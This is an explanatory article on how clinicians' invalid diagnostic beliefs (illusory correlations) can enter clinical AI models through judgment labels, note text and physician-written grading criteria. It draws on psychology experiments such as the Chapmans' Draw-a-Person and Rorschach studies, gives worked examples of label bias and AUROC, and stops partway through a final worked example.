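# Clinical AI trained on medical records and clinicians' invalid diagnostic associations

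## How clinicians' beliefs enter a model's training data

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's medical record to estimate what illness the patient has or what is likely to happen next. Developers train them on the records of past patients, much of which clinicians wrote. Some of clinicians' beliefs about signs and symptoms are wrong. One such error, which psychologists call an illusory correlation, is a reported association between two things that are unrelated, less related than reported, or related in the opposite direction. A model that learns from clinicians' records may pick up these errors along with sound medical knowledge.

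In a hypothetical case, a physician wrongly believes that white flecks on the fingernails indicate zinc deficiency. A blood test given to everyone would find the deficiency in 10 of every 100 patients, with or without flecks. But the physician seldom orders the test and relies mostly on the nails, and over the years records zinc deficiency for 30 of every 100 patients with flecks and 10 of every 100 without. A model trained on these records to predict the diagnosis will put the risk at about 30 percent for a new patient with flecks and about 10 percent for one without. The model accurately predicts what this physician will record, but its estimate for patients with flecks is three times their true rate of deficiency. Training on more records from the same physician would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

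### What a health record holds

An electronic health record is the running file that clinics and hospitals keep on a patient. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, list its usual contents: demographics, progress notes, problems, medications, vital signs, past history, immunizations, laboratory data and radiology reports. It may also include billing codes and what happens to the patient later. These entries vary considerably in how much they depend on someone's opinion.

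The clinician's written impression is opinion by definition, and orders for tests and drugs are decisions that follow from such opinions. The patient's recorded complaints also reflect the clinician's opinions, though less obviously, because the clinician chooses what to ask and what to write down. A physician who considers fingernail flecks a diagnostic sign looks for them and notes them, while a colleague who doesn't may never mention nails.

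A clinician's beliefs about zinc do not change the zinc level that a laboratory reports, but the laboratory measures it only because someone thought the test worth ordering, and a model can learn from that fact alone. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. The model's training data encodes a laboratory test as two separate events, a marker when staff collect the specimen and the result when it arrives. Between the two, the model's only information about the test is that someone wanted it. An earlier paper, *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data*, hypothesized that the process of care measurably distorts recorded values, but it found little sign of this in glucose readings from intensive care.

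Billing codes are less reliable than their tidy format suggests. According to ICD10monitor's *When the Coding Guidelines Meet the Two Controlling Systems*, the official guidelines for American hospitals require coders to code a condition as if it existed when the attending physician describes it at inpatient discharge as "probable", "suspected" or "still to be ruled out". A hunch about zinc can therefore get the same code as a confirmed case, even if the physician recorded it as a hunch. The heading "Uncertain Diagnosis" is still in the edition for fiscal year 2027, the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). Codes can also be missing for conditions that patients do have. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, point out that an algorithm cannot distinguish a patient who never had heart failure from one whose heart failure is recorded only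 in another hospital's files, because both lack the code.

Of the information in a medical record, later events depend least on clinicians' opinions, and death least of all. Some deaths may still go unrecorded, and Nagarathnam and colleagues note that their data may miss deaths at home. Clinicians partly decide whether patients are readmitted and how long they stay in hospital.

### How a model learns, and how developers test it

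*Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an explainer for physicians in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, defines features as the information that goes into a model, such as age or a blood result, and the label as the answer the model should give for each past patient. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the labels across a large set of patients.

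A model can do well on the patients it trained on by memorizing them, so developers run a held-out test, which uses records kept out of training. Epic split its data by patient, with 172 million people for training and 19.1 million for testing. Others split by date, which also shows whether a model still works after medical practice changes.

The usual performance measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who has the label a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

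The fingernail model shows what this number can hide. Suppose the held-out records cover 100 patients with flecks and 100 without. The physician diagnosed 40 of the 200, and 30 of those 40 had flecks. Of the 160 without the diagnosis, 90 had none. For a model with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of the share of labelled patients who get the high score and the share of unlabelled patients who get the low one:

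$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{30}{40} + \tfrac{90}{160}\right) \approx 0.66$$

If all 200 patients took the blood test, it would show that ten in each group have the deficiency. The same model's AUROC would fall to exactly 0.5 when scored against these results. The held-out test could not detect that the labels were wrong because it only checked the model against more labels of the same kind.

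Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, go through more training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, often with labels. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

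A clinician's belief can reach a model as the label it predicts, as an input it uses, or as text and grades that a language model learns from. One system may be exposed in all three ways.

### Beliefs as labels

Clinicians' beliefs enter the training data most directly when the developer trains the model to predict the clinician's conclusion. That conclusion is a judgment label, whereas an outcome label records what happened to the patient or what an independent test found. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* describes a similar problem in prescribing. If physicians mostly prescribed antibiotic X, a model trained on their choices will reproduce the habit, whether or not X was the best drug.

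Epic's model mixes labels of both kinds. It reads a patient's history as a sequence of coded events and learns to predict the next one. To estimate the risk of an event, its developers generate dozens of possible continuations and count how many contain that event. The patient histories come from Epic Cosmos, a pool of records that by August 2025 covered more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), which introduced the first version of the model. Diagnoses, procedures and medication orders make up much of what the model learns to predict. The current data contain 20.9 billion diagnoses and 6.07 million deaths, or about 3,400 recorded diagnoses for every recorded death.

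Nagarathnam and colleagues count a patient as a new case of asthma when a qualifying diagnosis code appears in two outpatient encounters or one acute encounter. The model's AUROC is 0.769 in adults and between 0.742 and 0.785 in children, depending on age. It can therefore rank patients by how likely they are to receive the code, but these figures don't show how well it ranks them by how likely they are to have asthma. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing their outcomes as "phenotypes in documentation", which may correspond more or less well to the underlying clinical events. For death, which depends much less on opinion, the AUROC ranges from 0.821 to 0.942. The developers say the model still has several shortcomings to address before routine clinical use.

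*When algorithms infer gender* describes how researchers normally build a phenotype, which is a rule for inferring a condition from the record. They combine codes, prescriptions and notes into a rule, then validate it against a gold-standard label. If that label comes from another clinician's reading of the same chart, validation will not catch a belief that both clinicians share.

Lang1, a family of language models from the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, was fine-tuned on nearly the whole range of labels. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning it to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, an insurer's initial refusal to pay, and a comorbidity score (a measure of how much chronic illness a patient has) computed from diagnosis codes. Fine-tuning on each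 task raised the AUROC of the one-billion-parameter version from 0.56 to 0.96 for death and from 0.54 to 0.90 for the comorbidity score. The death predictions were checked against what happened to the patients, but the comorbidity predictions were checked against how the hospital had coded them.

The word "outcome" doesn't always make clear which kind of label a developer has used. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) builds questions from the notes in MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston hospital, and takes the answers from later notes. A later note may record a death or a culture result, but it may also record that the physician now thinks the patient has pneumonia.

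### Beliefs as inputs

A model that predicts an objective outcome, such as death, can still use clinicians' opinions as input. Lang1 predicts mortality from the admission note, in which a physician records the patient's history and examination. Its predecessor, NYUTron, also uses physicians' notes. In 2023, NYU Langone Health announced in *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care* that its hospitals were using NYUTron to predict readmission.

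Training a model to predict an outcome, such as death, partly corrects for clinicians' invalid associations. If the words "zinc deficiency" in a note don't help predict who dies, giving them weight won't improve the model's predictions. But a clinician's opinion often does help predict the outcome, because the clinician may have noticed something that no field in the record captures, and because the opinion leads to treatment, which changes what happens next. So a phrase can predict the outcome even if the clinician had no good reason for writing it.

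A general-purpose language model that reads a chart without having trained on the hospital's outcomes lacks that corrective, and this arrangement is now common. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports on an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital that runs on Qwen3-235B, a general model from Alibaba. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. In an earlier pilot, most requests were for summaries, information from the file and draft notes. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Health* (Becker's) describes a feature launched in January 2026 that lets patients connect their own medical records to ChatGPT. In both settings, the model receives any mistaken impression in the notes as part of its evidence. When the hospital assistant drafts the next note, it may put that impression back into the record in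 new words, which makes it look like a second opinion.

### Beliefs as text and as grades

A model pretrained on clinical notes learns to predict what clinicians write. If physicians at a hospital often follow "white flecks on nails" with "likely zinc deficiency", a model makes fewer errors by predicting the second phrase after the first, so training teaches it to do so. Jiang and colleagues pretrained Lang1 on about 180 million notes from NYU Langone, mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text. They also tested it on five hospital tasks during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Its scores stayed close to chance or below, while its reading comprehension improved steadily.

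The experiment shows that two fairly small models could not use their pretraining to forecast deaths, readmissions and similar outcomes. It did not measure the associations the models had learned between signs and diagnoses, and those associations are what next-token prediction on notes trains most directly. The result therefore doesn't support the reassuring conclusion that pretraining teaches models little about patients.

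Physicians' views can also enter training data through the criteria they write for grading a model's answers. HealthBench is a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI uses to evaluate its models. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points. Researchers have since used HealthBench for training as well. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of the conversations to train models of up to 14 billion parameters, with a larger model as grader, and holds out the remaining 1,000 for evaluation. *MetaRubric* (2026) also starts from the physicians' criteria and point values when it computes rewards, and keeps the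 hardest conversations for testing.

If one of those criteria gave points for asking about fingernails, the trained model would learn to ask about fingernails. It might well score higher on the held-out conversations for doing so, since the same group of physicians wrote the criteria there. The fingernail model's 0.66 reflects the same problem. However, physicians writing grading criteria have more time to think than those scribbling a diagnosis at the end of a shift, and they know that others will use what they write. Fewer idiosyncratic beliefs would therefore probably get through, but beliefs that most of the profession shares still would.

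How the large companies use these grades is less clear. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback becomes criteria for measuring models and "informs how ChatGPT responds". It does not say that the criteria are also used as a training reward.

### The question in exact form

These systems show that the routes exist and that developers use them, but not that any particular false belief has entered training data this way. Less of the wider literature addresses this question than its size suggests. Perets and colleagues reviewed 116 empirical studies of bias in health records and found that most concerned missing or poorly labelled data, while far fewer examined clinicians' biases. They had excluded another 45 papers that showed differences between patient groups without evidence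 that bias caused them. Their search also excluded psychiatry and psychology.

Here $S$ is the presence of a sign, $D$ is the disorder and $Y$ is the diagnosis in the record. The patients' association is the difference in how often patients with and without the sign have the disorder, $P(D \mid S) - P(D \mid \text{not } S)$. The clinician's association is the difference in how often the clinician records the diagnosis for those two groups, $P(Y \mid S) - P(Y \mid \text{not } S)$. In the fingernail case, the first is zero and the second is 20 percentage points.

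Real records will often mix diagnoses based on a test with diagnoses based on the clinician's belief. Suppose the physician had sent a random half of all patients for the blood test and recorded the result, and had gone by the nails for the rest. The recorded rate would then be 20 percent with flecks and 10 percent without. A model trained on those records would learn a difference of 10 points, half of what it would have learned if the physician had gone by the nails for everyone. The actual arithmetic is worse, because physicians do not choose at random whom to test. So for any given sign and any model trained on clinical records, one can ask whether the learned association comes from the clinician, the patients, or both, and in what proportion.

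## Illusory correlations in clinical judgment

The physician who diagnoses zinc deficiency from fingernails is hypothetical, but psychologists have documented similar beliefs among practicing clinicians since the 1960s. They have also found that students with no clinical training form the same beliefs after looking through a stack of cases.

The American psychologist Loren Chapman introduced the term illusory correlation in 1967. *Illusory Correlation*, a 2015 encyclopedia entry by Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, quotes his definition, which has the same three cases as the one given earlier: the reported correlation is absent, weaker than reported, or reversed. Fingernail flecks are an example of the first case. To apply the definition to a clinical sign, a researcher has to establish the sign's validity, meaning how well it predicts the patient's true condition, without relying on the clinician's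 opinion.

In his first experiment, Chapman showed students pairs of words, each pair equally often, and asked how often the pairs had appeared. According to OpenJDM's *Illusory correlations*, the students reported pairs related in meaning, like "lion-tiger", as more frequent than pairs like "hat-tiger". If signs and symptoms work the same way, a clinician could sincerely remember a pattern in patients that actually comes from the meanings of words.

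### Drawings and symptoms

Loren and Jean Chapman tested this idea on the Draw-a-Person test, in which a clinician asks a patient to draw people and infers symptoms and personality traits from the drawings. Schaeffer (1964) had already noted, in *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test*, that studies had typically failed to support specific hypotheses about the drawings.

The Chapmans first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing were associated with which symptoms. Their answers agreed closely. Watts and colleagues report that 91 percent linked atypical eyes to suspiciousness and 82 percent linked a large or emphasized head to intelligence.

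The Chapmans then tested whether students would see these links in materials that did not contain them. Bowling Green State University's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003) summarizes six such experiments. In the first, 108 introductory psychology students looked through 45 drawings. Each came with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about his manliness. The statements described six symptoms that the clinicians had listed, and the Chapmans paired them with the drawings so that no feature was associated with any symptom. Afterwards, the students described what people with each symptom tended to draw. They reported the same links as the clinicians, such as unusual eyes for suspicious people and broad shoulders for men worried about their manliness.

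Another 56 students studied the drawings on three successive days and still reported the links. The Chapmans also offered a $20 prize for the most accurate judgments, first to 41 students who had extra time and then to 42 who could sort the cards and take notes. The illusory correlations persisted in both groups, so haste and lack of effort are not good explanations.

The other two experiments provide more evidence about where the links came from. The Chapmans described the test to 44 students without showing them any drawings, and these students guessed the same links. For 38 others, the Chapmans reversed the evidence, so that suspicious people, for instance, drew unusual eyes less often than others did. These students reported the expected links less often, but the links showed "surprisingly strong survival in the face of negative evidence", as quoted by BGSU. Students evidently held the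 associations before they saw any drawings and then took the drawings as confirmation.

The effect also appears outside psychiatric testing. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) looked for it in graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. They gave people with no knowledge of graphology 40 handwriting samples, each paired with an invented personality profile. When the pairings were random, participants still perceived the relationships that graphologists claim, such as one between large writing and egotism. In a second experiment, they built in correlations close to 1 that agreed with graphology for some participants and contradicted it for others. Even after the researchers accounted for these correlations, participants' judgments leaned toward the graphologists' claims.

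These results weaken the common argument that a clinical sign can be trusted because experienced people agree about it. In earlier research that King and Koehler review, graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for people with no training. Much of the experts' agreement therefore did not require expertise, and neither group's agreement made the interpretations valid. Clinicians continued to use drawing tests after the Chapmans published their findings. *Drawing Techniques in Assessment*, which reviews surveys from 1989 to 2015, found these tests among the 15 most used in 23 of 49 studies of practice settings. Developers have since begun to use AI to interpret drawings.

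### Valid signs that clinicians missed

A clinician who believes in a worthless sign might still use good ones. The Chapmans examined this in 1969 with the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in ten inkblots. They chose supposed signs of male homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual then classed as a disorder.

Earlier research had found that homosexual men were more likely than others to see a monster in the fourth inkblot, or a figure that was part human and part animal in the fifth. Neither response has any obvious connection with homosexuality. Responses that did seem connected, such as seeing buttocks, genitals or women's clothing, were no more common among homosexual men than among others.

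The Chapmans asked 32 practicing clinicians what they had seen in their own patients. The clinicians mostly named the invalid signs, and almost all missed the two valid ones. According to BGSU, a separate rating study found that the invalid signs had strong verbal associations with homosexuality.

The student experiments that followed varied which signs the cards contained and which of them correlated with homosexuality. When no sign did, students reported the invalid signs, as the clinicians had. When the Chapmans made the valid signs correlate with homosexuality, students still reported the invalid ones. Students noticed the valid signs only when the Chapmans removed the invalid ones, and they stopped reporting the valid signs once the correlation was gone.

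So the students could detect a real correlation between an unfamiliar sign and a condition, but not when a more plausible sign also drew their attention. If this also happens in practice, a clinician's false belief adds a worthless association to the record and hides a useful one. A model trained on that clinician's diagnoses would have little chance of learning the useful sign, however many patients showed it.

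### What training changed

The Draw-a-Person and Rorschach tests leave much to interpretation, so a more structured test might prevent the problem. Dowling and Graham (1976) studied the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a widely used personality questionnaire that yields scores on a set of clinical scales. Clinicians had begun referring to the scales by number instead of by names such as "Depression", but Dowling and Graham suspected that many still thought in terms of the old names.

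Researchers paired the names of the ten MMPI scales with descriptions of behavior, such as sleeping whenever possible or often complaining about one's health. No behavior appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates nevertheless reported that six of the ten behaviors went with particular scales. Graduate students who had completed a course on the MMPI reported this for nine.

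This is likely because the course taught the graduate students what each scale was supposed to measure, which gave them firmer expectations about the behavior that should go with it. Watts and colleagues suggest that the tendency does not necessarily decrease with clinical experience. That goes a little beyond the experiment, since taking a course is not the same as spending years seeing patients, and the experiment used only ten descriptions. But the result is evidence against the assumption that training removes illusory correlations. BGSU cites a 1989 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who concluded from earlier evidence that experienced clinicians' judgments were no more valid than those of others. Dawes described the belief that experience improves judgment as itself an illusory correlation.

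### Counting the cases that fit

To find out whether a sign goes with a disorder, a clinician needs four numbers. Suppose the physician from the fingernail example moves to a clinic for people with very poor diets, where most patients have white flecks and most have zinc deficiency. A blood test of 100 patients there gives these results:

| | Zinc deficiency | No deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **Flecks** | 64 (cell *a*) | 16 (cell *b*) |
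| **No flecks** | 16 (cell *c*) | 4 (cell *d*) |

Comparing the rates of deficiency with and without flecks gives a patients' association of zero:

$$P(D \mid S) - P(D \mid \text{not } S) = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{c}{c+d} = \frac{64}{80} - \frac{16}{20} = 0$$

Flecks do not help predict the deficiency here, because 80 percent of patients have it with or without them. Psychologists call such a set of cases a null contingency. Yet the physician has met 64 patients with both flecks and deficiency, and will remember many of them. Even a careful count would find 68 cases that fit the belief (*a* and *d*) and 32 that do not (*b* and *c*). The flecks look like an excellent sign because both they and the deficiency are common in this clinic.

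Watts and colleagues write that people generally pay too much attention to cell *a*, where both events occur, and have trouble remembering occasions when nothing happened. In experiments that BGSU summarizes, Arkes and Harkness (1983) tried to identify each participant's method of judging the association. When participants had to rely on memory, 13 used cell *a* alone, ten compared *a* with *b*, and five compared the cases that fit with those that did not. Only five used the correct method, which is to compare the two rates. In another of their experiments, adding cases to cell *d* lowered people's estimates of the association, although it should have raised them.

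Prior belief explains better than poor counting why people link eyes with suspiciousness and not, say, with intelligence. An experiment by Boggiano and colleagues (1987) illustrates the effect of prior belief. Students saw 30 cases and judged how strongly rewards went with increased interest in academic work, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their average answer was 0.77 when the cases contained no correlation and 0.75 when they contained a correlation of −0.55, so the evidence made almost no difference. The researchers then replaced rewards and interest with "X" and "Y" for 23 other students. According to BGSU, the averages became −0.02 and −0.37, fairly close to the actual correlations.

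King and Koehler describe several points where an expectation could have this effect. It suggests which relationships to look for, so others may go unnoticed. It also affects how people read ambiguous features, so a clinician who already suspects paranoia may see the eyes in a drawing as odd when a colleague would not. Cases that fit the expectation may then get more weight in the final judgment or be easier to remember. The effect on ambiguous features is especially troublesome in medical records, because a clinician's belief may influence whether the sign itself appears in the notes.

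In a well-known medical example, many people with arthritis believe that their pain depends on the weather. Redelmeier and Tversky (1996) compared patients' symptoms with local weather over 15 months and found no correlation, although nearly all of the patients believed in one. The patients, not their physicians, made this mistake, but their belief can still enter the record, since a physician who writes "joint pain worse in wet weather" may be accurately reporting what the patient said.

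### Whether the laboratory exaggerates the problem

Students judging fictional patients are an imperfect substitute for clinicians who treat real ones. Clinicians have more knowledge and more at stake, and they see patients over months or years, so one could reasonably expect them to make fewer of these errors.

The Chapmans also had evidence from practicing clinicians, who reported the invalid signs in both the 1967 and the 1969 surveys. The student experiments were an attempt to explain why. BGSU also describes a laboratory study of 34 mental health professionals by Casas and colleagues (1983). The professionals saw 48 cards that each paired a student's gender and sexual orientation with a characteristic, and later had to match the students with the characteristics. They made fewer errors when the pairing fitted a stereotype. Because the cards contained real correlations, the study did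 not test whether professionals see correlations where none exist, but it shows that expectations distorted their memory of the evidence they were shown.

Practice also gives clinicians worse evidence than the Chapmans gave their students. Every card in the experiments showed the sign and the supposed symptom together, and the students could examine all 45 drawings within a short time. A clinician may learn the truth about a patient much later or not at all. Sometimes the only available answer is a diagnosis that already depends on the sign. The Depression Index, a score computed from Rorschach responses, may be an example. In the data published with the scoring system, about 75 percent of hospital patients with depression had a high score, compared with 3 percent of people who were not patients. Other researchers generally failed to find a relationship between the index and depression. Wood,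 Nezworski and Stejskal suggest one possible explanation in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*: whoever diagnosed the original patients may have seen their Rorschach results, in which case the index would partly have been predicting diagnoses based on the same test.

Another objection is that the participants were being reasonable. A few dozen cards should not make someone abandon a well-founded belief, and most expectations about which things occur together outside the laboratory are probably sound. BGSU cites a review by Alloy and Tabachnik (1984), who argued that people combine prior expectations with current evidence and that researchers should ask which strategies are accurate in everyday life over the long run. This is a fair defense of how the students reasoned, but it is weaker for the Draw-a-Person test, where the expectation was also wrong about real patients. A model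 trained on a mistaken diagnosis learns the same thing whether or not the clinician had good reasons for it.

The objection is stronger on two other points. One is that susceptibility varies a good deal between people. In a 1997 dissertation by Brant, 20 students read 80 statements by a hypothetical man, divided equally among the four cells so that his negative remarks were aimed at women no more often than his other remarks were. Six of the students concluded that he was sexist, according to BGSU. An error that only some clinicians make would be diluted in the records of a whole hospital.

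The surveys asked clinicians what they believed and did not examine the diagnoses they made. A psychologist who says that odd eyes suggest suspiciousness may give them little weight when an interview and a history point elsewhere. The experiments are therefore good evidence that clinicians hold invalid beliefs and that these beliefs can survive contrary evidence, but they do not measure how much the beliefs affect recorded diagnoses. Most of the experiments also concern psychological tests with unusually vague signs. The effect may well be smaller in areas of medicine where a blood test or a scan soon settles the diagnosis.

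### Four faults in a clinician's use of signs

Clinicians can misjudge a sign in several ways, which have different consequences for a model. The table below uses hypothetical figures, in percentage points, to compare the sign's association with a disorder among patients to its association with that disorder in the clinician's recorded diagnoses.

| Fault | Patients' association | Clinician's association | Example |
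|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless sign believed | 0 | 20 | Atypical eyes in a drawing as a sign of suspiciousness |
| Valid sign overweighted | 10 | 30 | Chest pain, when physicians rely on it too heavily to decide whom to test for a heart attack |
| Valid sign neglected | 20 | 0 | The monster in the fourth Rorschach inkblot |
| Random inconsistency | 20 | 16 | Different diagnoses from the same clinician for the same chart |

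Chapman's definition covers worthless signs, overweighted signs, and signs that point in the opposite direction from what the clinician thinks. This last group is best treated as a more harmful kind of worthless sign. The definition does not cover neglected signs, because the clinician reports a weaker association than the one that exists. Some psychologists call this an invisible correlation.

Random inconsistency is a different sort of problem, because it has no consistent direction. The figure of 16 in the table assumes a clinician who would correctly diagnose the disorder in 30 percent of patients with the sign and 10 percent of those without it, except that one diagnosis in ten flips by chance. The recorded rates then become 34 percent and 18 percent:

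$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 70 = 34 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 90 = 18$$

The difference shrinks from 20 points to 16, but patients with the sign still have the higher rate. With enough records, a model can learn to rank the two groups correctly despite the noise. But as in the fingernail case, more records would not correct the model's error if clinicians relied on a worthless sign, overweighted a valid one or neglected it.

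Researchers can measure a clinician's inconsistency by presenting the same chart twice and comparing the answers, even if they don't know the patient's true condition. That method would not reveal the other faults. A clinician who always takes odd eyes as a sign of suspiciousness would give the same answer both times and appear perfectly reliable.

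## Judgment labels and outcome labels

To find a mistaken belief that a clinician applies consistently, a researcher needs a measure of the patient's condition that the belief could not have influenced. Developers face the same problem when they choose a model's labels. Judgment labels, such as a diagnosis in a note or an order for a test, record the clinician's view. Outcome labels, such as death or a biopsy result, are meant to be independent of that view.

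Developers have often chosen judgment labels. Obermeyer (2023), a physician who studies machine learning in health care, cites work on detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and many studies of electrocardiograms and digital pathology. Obermeyer writes that an algorithm trained this way learns "how to automate human judgment". Sometimes that is the goal, as when a clinic without an eye specialist may want a model that grades photographs of the retina as a specialist would. But the model will tend to repeat the specialist's errors, and it can do so in far more patients than any specialist could see.

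### Six labels that test the distinction

Almost every label in a medical record involves some judgment, so some labels are hard to classify as judgment or outcome labels. A practical test is to ask, for each sign, whether a clinician's belief in that sign could have changed the label.

Whether a biopsy result is an outcome label or a judgment label depends on how it is used. A pathologist produces the result by examining tissue under a microscope, and pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline samples. Suppose a dermatologist wrongly believes that moles on the left side of the body are more often cancerous. If the pathologist looks only at the cells, this belief cannot change the result, so the biopsy works as an outcome label for testing the belief. The belief can still affect which moles the dermatologist removes, which creates selective labels, meaning that researchers know the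 outcomes only of patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat. For a model that reads microscope slides, however, biopsy results are judgment labels, because they depend on the pathologist's own beliefs about what cancerous cells look like.

A radiologist's report is closer to pure judgment. The image is physical evidence, but the report is one radiologist's interpretation of it, and that radiologist has usually seen the referring doctor's reason for ordering the scan. A request that mentions "likely pneumonia" may make the radiologist more likely to read a faint shadow as pneumonia, so the referring doctor's belief can influence a label that appears to come from a machine.

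A billing code's independence from clinicians' judgment depends on the evidence behind it. A code for a broken wrist usually rests on an X-ray, while a hospital's code for pneumonia may rest on a diagnosis recorded as "probable" in the discharge note. The two codes look alike in the data, so a developer who trains on codes usually has a mixture of judgments and test results in unknown proportions.

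The cost of a patient's care is a good outcome label for a model meant to predict spending, since insurers record it accurately and it is not a clinician's diagnosis. It is a much weaker measure of illness, because it also reflects whether the patient sought care, what doctors offered and what the insurer would pay for.

The label for sepsis combines test results with clinicians' decisions. The 2016 international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an abnormal response to infection. To apply this definition to hospital records, researchers typically look for a rise of at least two points in a score of organ function and for evidence that clinicians suspected an infection, such as orders for antibiotics and cultures. The score comes mostly from laboratory values and vital signs, but the orders depend on clinicians' judgment. Two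 patients with identical blood results can therefore get different labels because only one of their doctors ordered cultures. A model can do well at predicting this label partly by learning which patients doctors tend to suspect of having an infection.

Psychiatric diagnoses are the hardest case because no blood test or scan can settle whether someone has, for example, major depression. Clinicians diagnose it from what patients say and how they behave, using criteria written by expert committees. Structured interviews make clinicians more consistent, but they would not remove a false belief that all the interviewers share. A model could instead predict events such as suicide attempts or hospital admissions, but these are not the same as depression. There may be no criterion for depression that is wholly independent of judgment.

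Researchers can still separate the judgment from the sign. To test whether odd eyes in a drawing indicate suspiciousness, they can have a clinician interview the patients without seeing their drawings, then compare the clinician's conclusions with the drawings. Those conclusions are opinions, but a belief about drawn eyes could not have influenced them. The published data on the Rorschach's Depression Index may have lacked this separation.

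### Random error and systematic error

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, provide a framework for the ways in which a recorded label can differ from what decision-makers actually care about. They call this problem target variable bias and describe five sources of it:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the label and the condition it stands for, or in other words label bias. A diagnosis that rests on a worthless sign is an example.
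- Intervention effects occur when a decision changes the outcome. If doctors treat everyone who has a warning sign, and the treatment works, the sign may look harmless in the data.
- Selective labels leave gaps, because nobody observes what would have happened under the decision that the clinician did not take.
- Selection bias arises when patients' characteristics influenced past decisions, so that some groups are over- or underrepresented among those with known outcomes.
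- Confounding occurs when something missing from the data, such as how ill a patient looked, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Measurement error can occur in any prediction task, including one where specialists grade stored images. The other four sources matter only when the decision also affects the outcome, as it does in most clinical care.

According to Guerdan and colleagues, building a predictive model involves two steps, although many developers notice only one. The developer first adopts a measurement model, an assumption about how the available label relates to the condition of interest, and then trains a prediction model to reproduce that label. A held-out test evaluates only the prediction model, because the held-out data don't contain the true condition either. Guerdan and colleagues list five earlier methods for combining human and machine decisions that assume the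 label and the target are the same.

They also borrow measurement theory's distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a measure is, which corresponds roughly to statistical variance, while validity is how well it captures the intended condition, which corresponds roughly to bias. A short calculation shows why the distinction matters for clinical signs.

As before, $D$ is the disorder, $S$ is the sign and $Y$ is the recorded diagnosis. Suppose clinicians diagnose a fraction $s$ of the patients who have the disorder and correctly rule it out in a fraction $c$ of those who do not. Suppose also that these fractions are the same whether or not the patient has the sign, so that the errors are random with respect to it. The diagnoses recorded for patients with the sign then consist of correct ones and false alarms:

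$$P(Y \mid S) = s\,P(D \mid S) + (1-c)\,\bigl(1 - P(D \mid S)\bigr)$$

The same equation holds for patients without the sign. Subtracting one from the other gives the clinician's association in terms of the patients' association:

$$P(Y \mid S) - P(Y \mid \text{not } S) = (s + c - 1)\,\bigl[P(D \mid S) - P(D \mid \text{not } S)\bigr]$$

If clinicians find 80 percent of cases and correctly clear 90 percent of the other patients, the multiplier is 0.7, so a true difference of 20 percentage points becomes 14 in the records. As long as clinicians do better than chance, the multiplier is positive, and a model will still learn that the sign indicates higher risk. A true difference of zero stays at zero, however inaccurate the clinicians are, so random errors of this kind could never make white flecks on the nails look like a sign of zinc deficiency.

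For that to happen, clinicians' errors must depend on whether the sign is present. Clinicians might make more false-positive diagnoses when it is present, or miss more cases when it is absent. The single multiplier then no longer applies, and the recorded association can be larger than the true one, smaller, or in the opposite direction.

Random error can still badly distort a model's estimates of absolute risk, especially for rare disorders. If 1 percent of patients have a disorder and clinicians find 80 percent of the cases but wrongly diagnose 5 percent of everyone else, about 5.8 percent of patients will have the diagnosis. A model trained on those diagnoses could rank patients sensibly and still estimate their average risk at nearly six times the true figure.

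### A worked example with 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical clinic, 200 of 1,000 patients show a certain sign. Ten percent of patients with the sign have a particular disease, as do 10 percent of those without it, so the sign is useless for diagnosing the disease. But the clinicians believe the sign indicates the disease, and they diagnose it in 30 percent of patients with the sign and 5 percent of those without it.

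| | Patients | Have the disease | Receive the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| **No sign** | 800 | 80 | 40 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

A developer trains a model on these diagnoses, with the sign as its only input. The model learns to report a risk of 30 percent for patients with the sign and 5 percent for the rest. The developer then tests it on 1,000 more patients from the same clinic, who happen to have the same numbers. The sign is present in 60 of the 100 patients with a diagnosis and absent in 760 of the 900 without one. The AUROC follows from the same formula as in the fingernail example.

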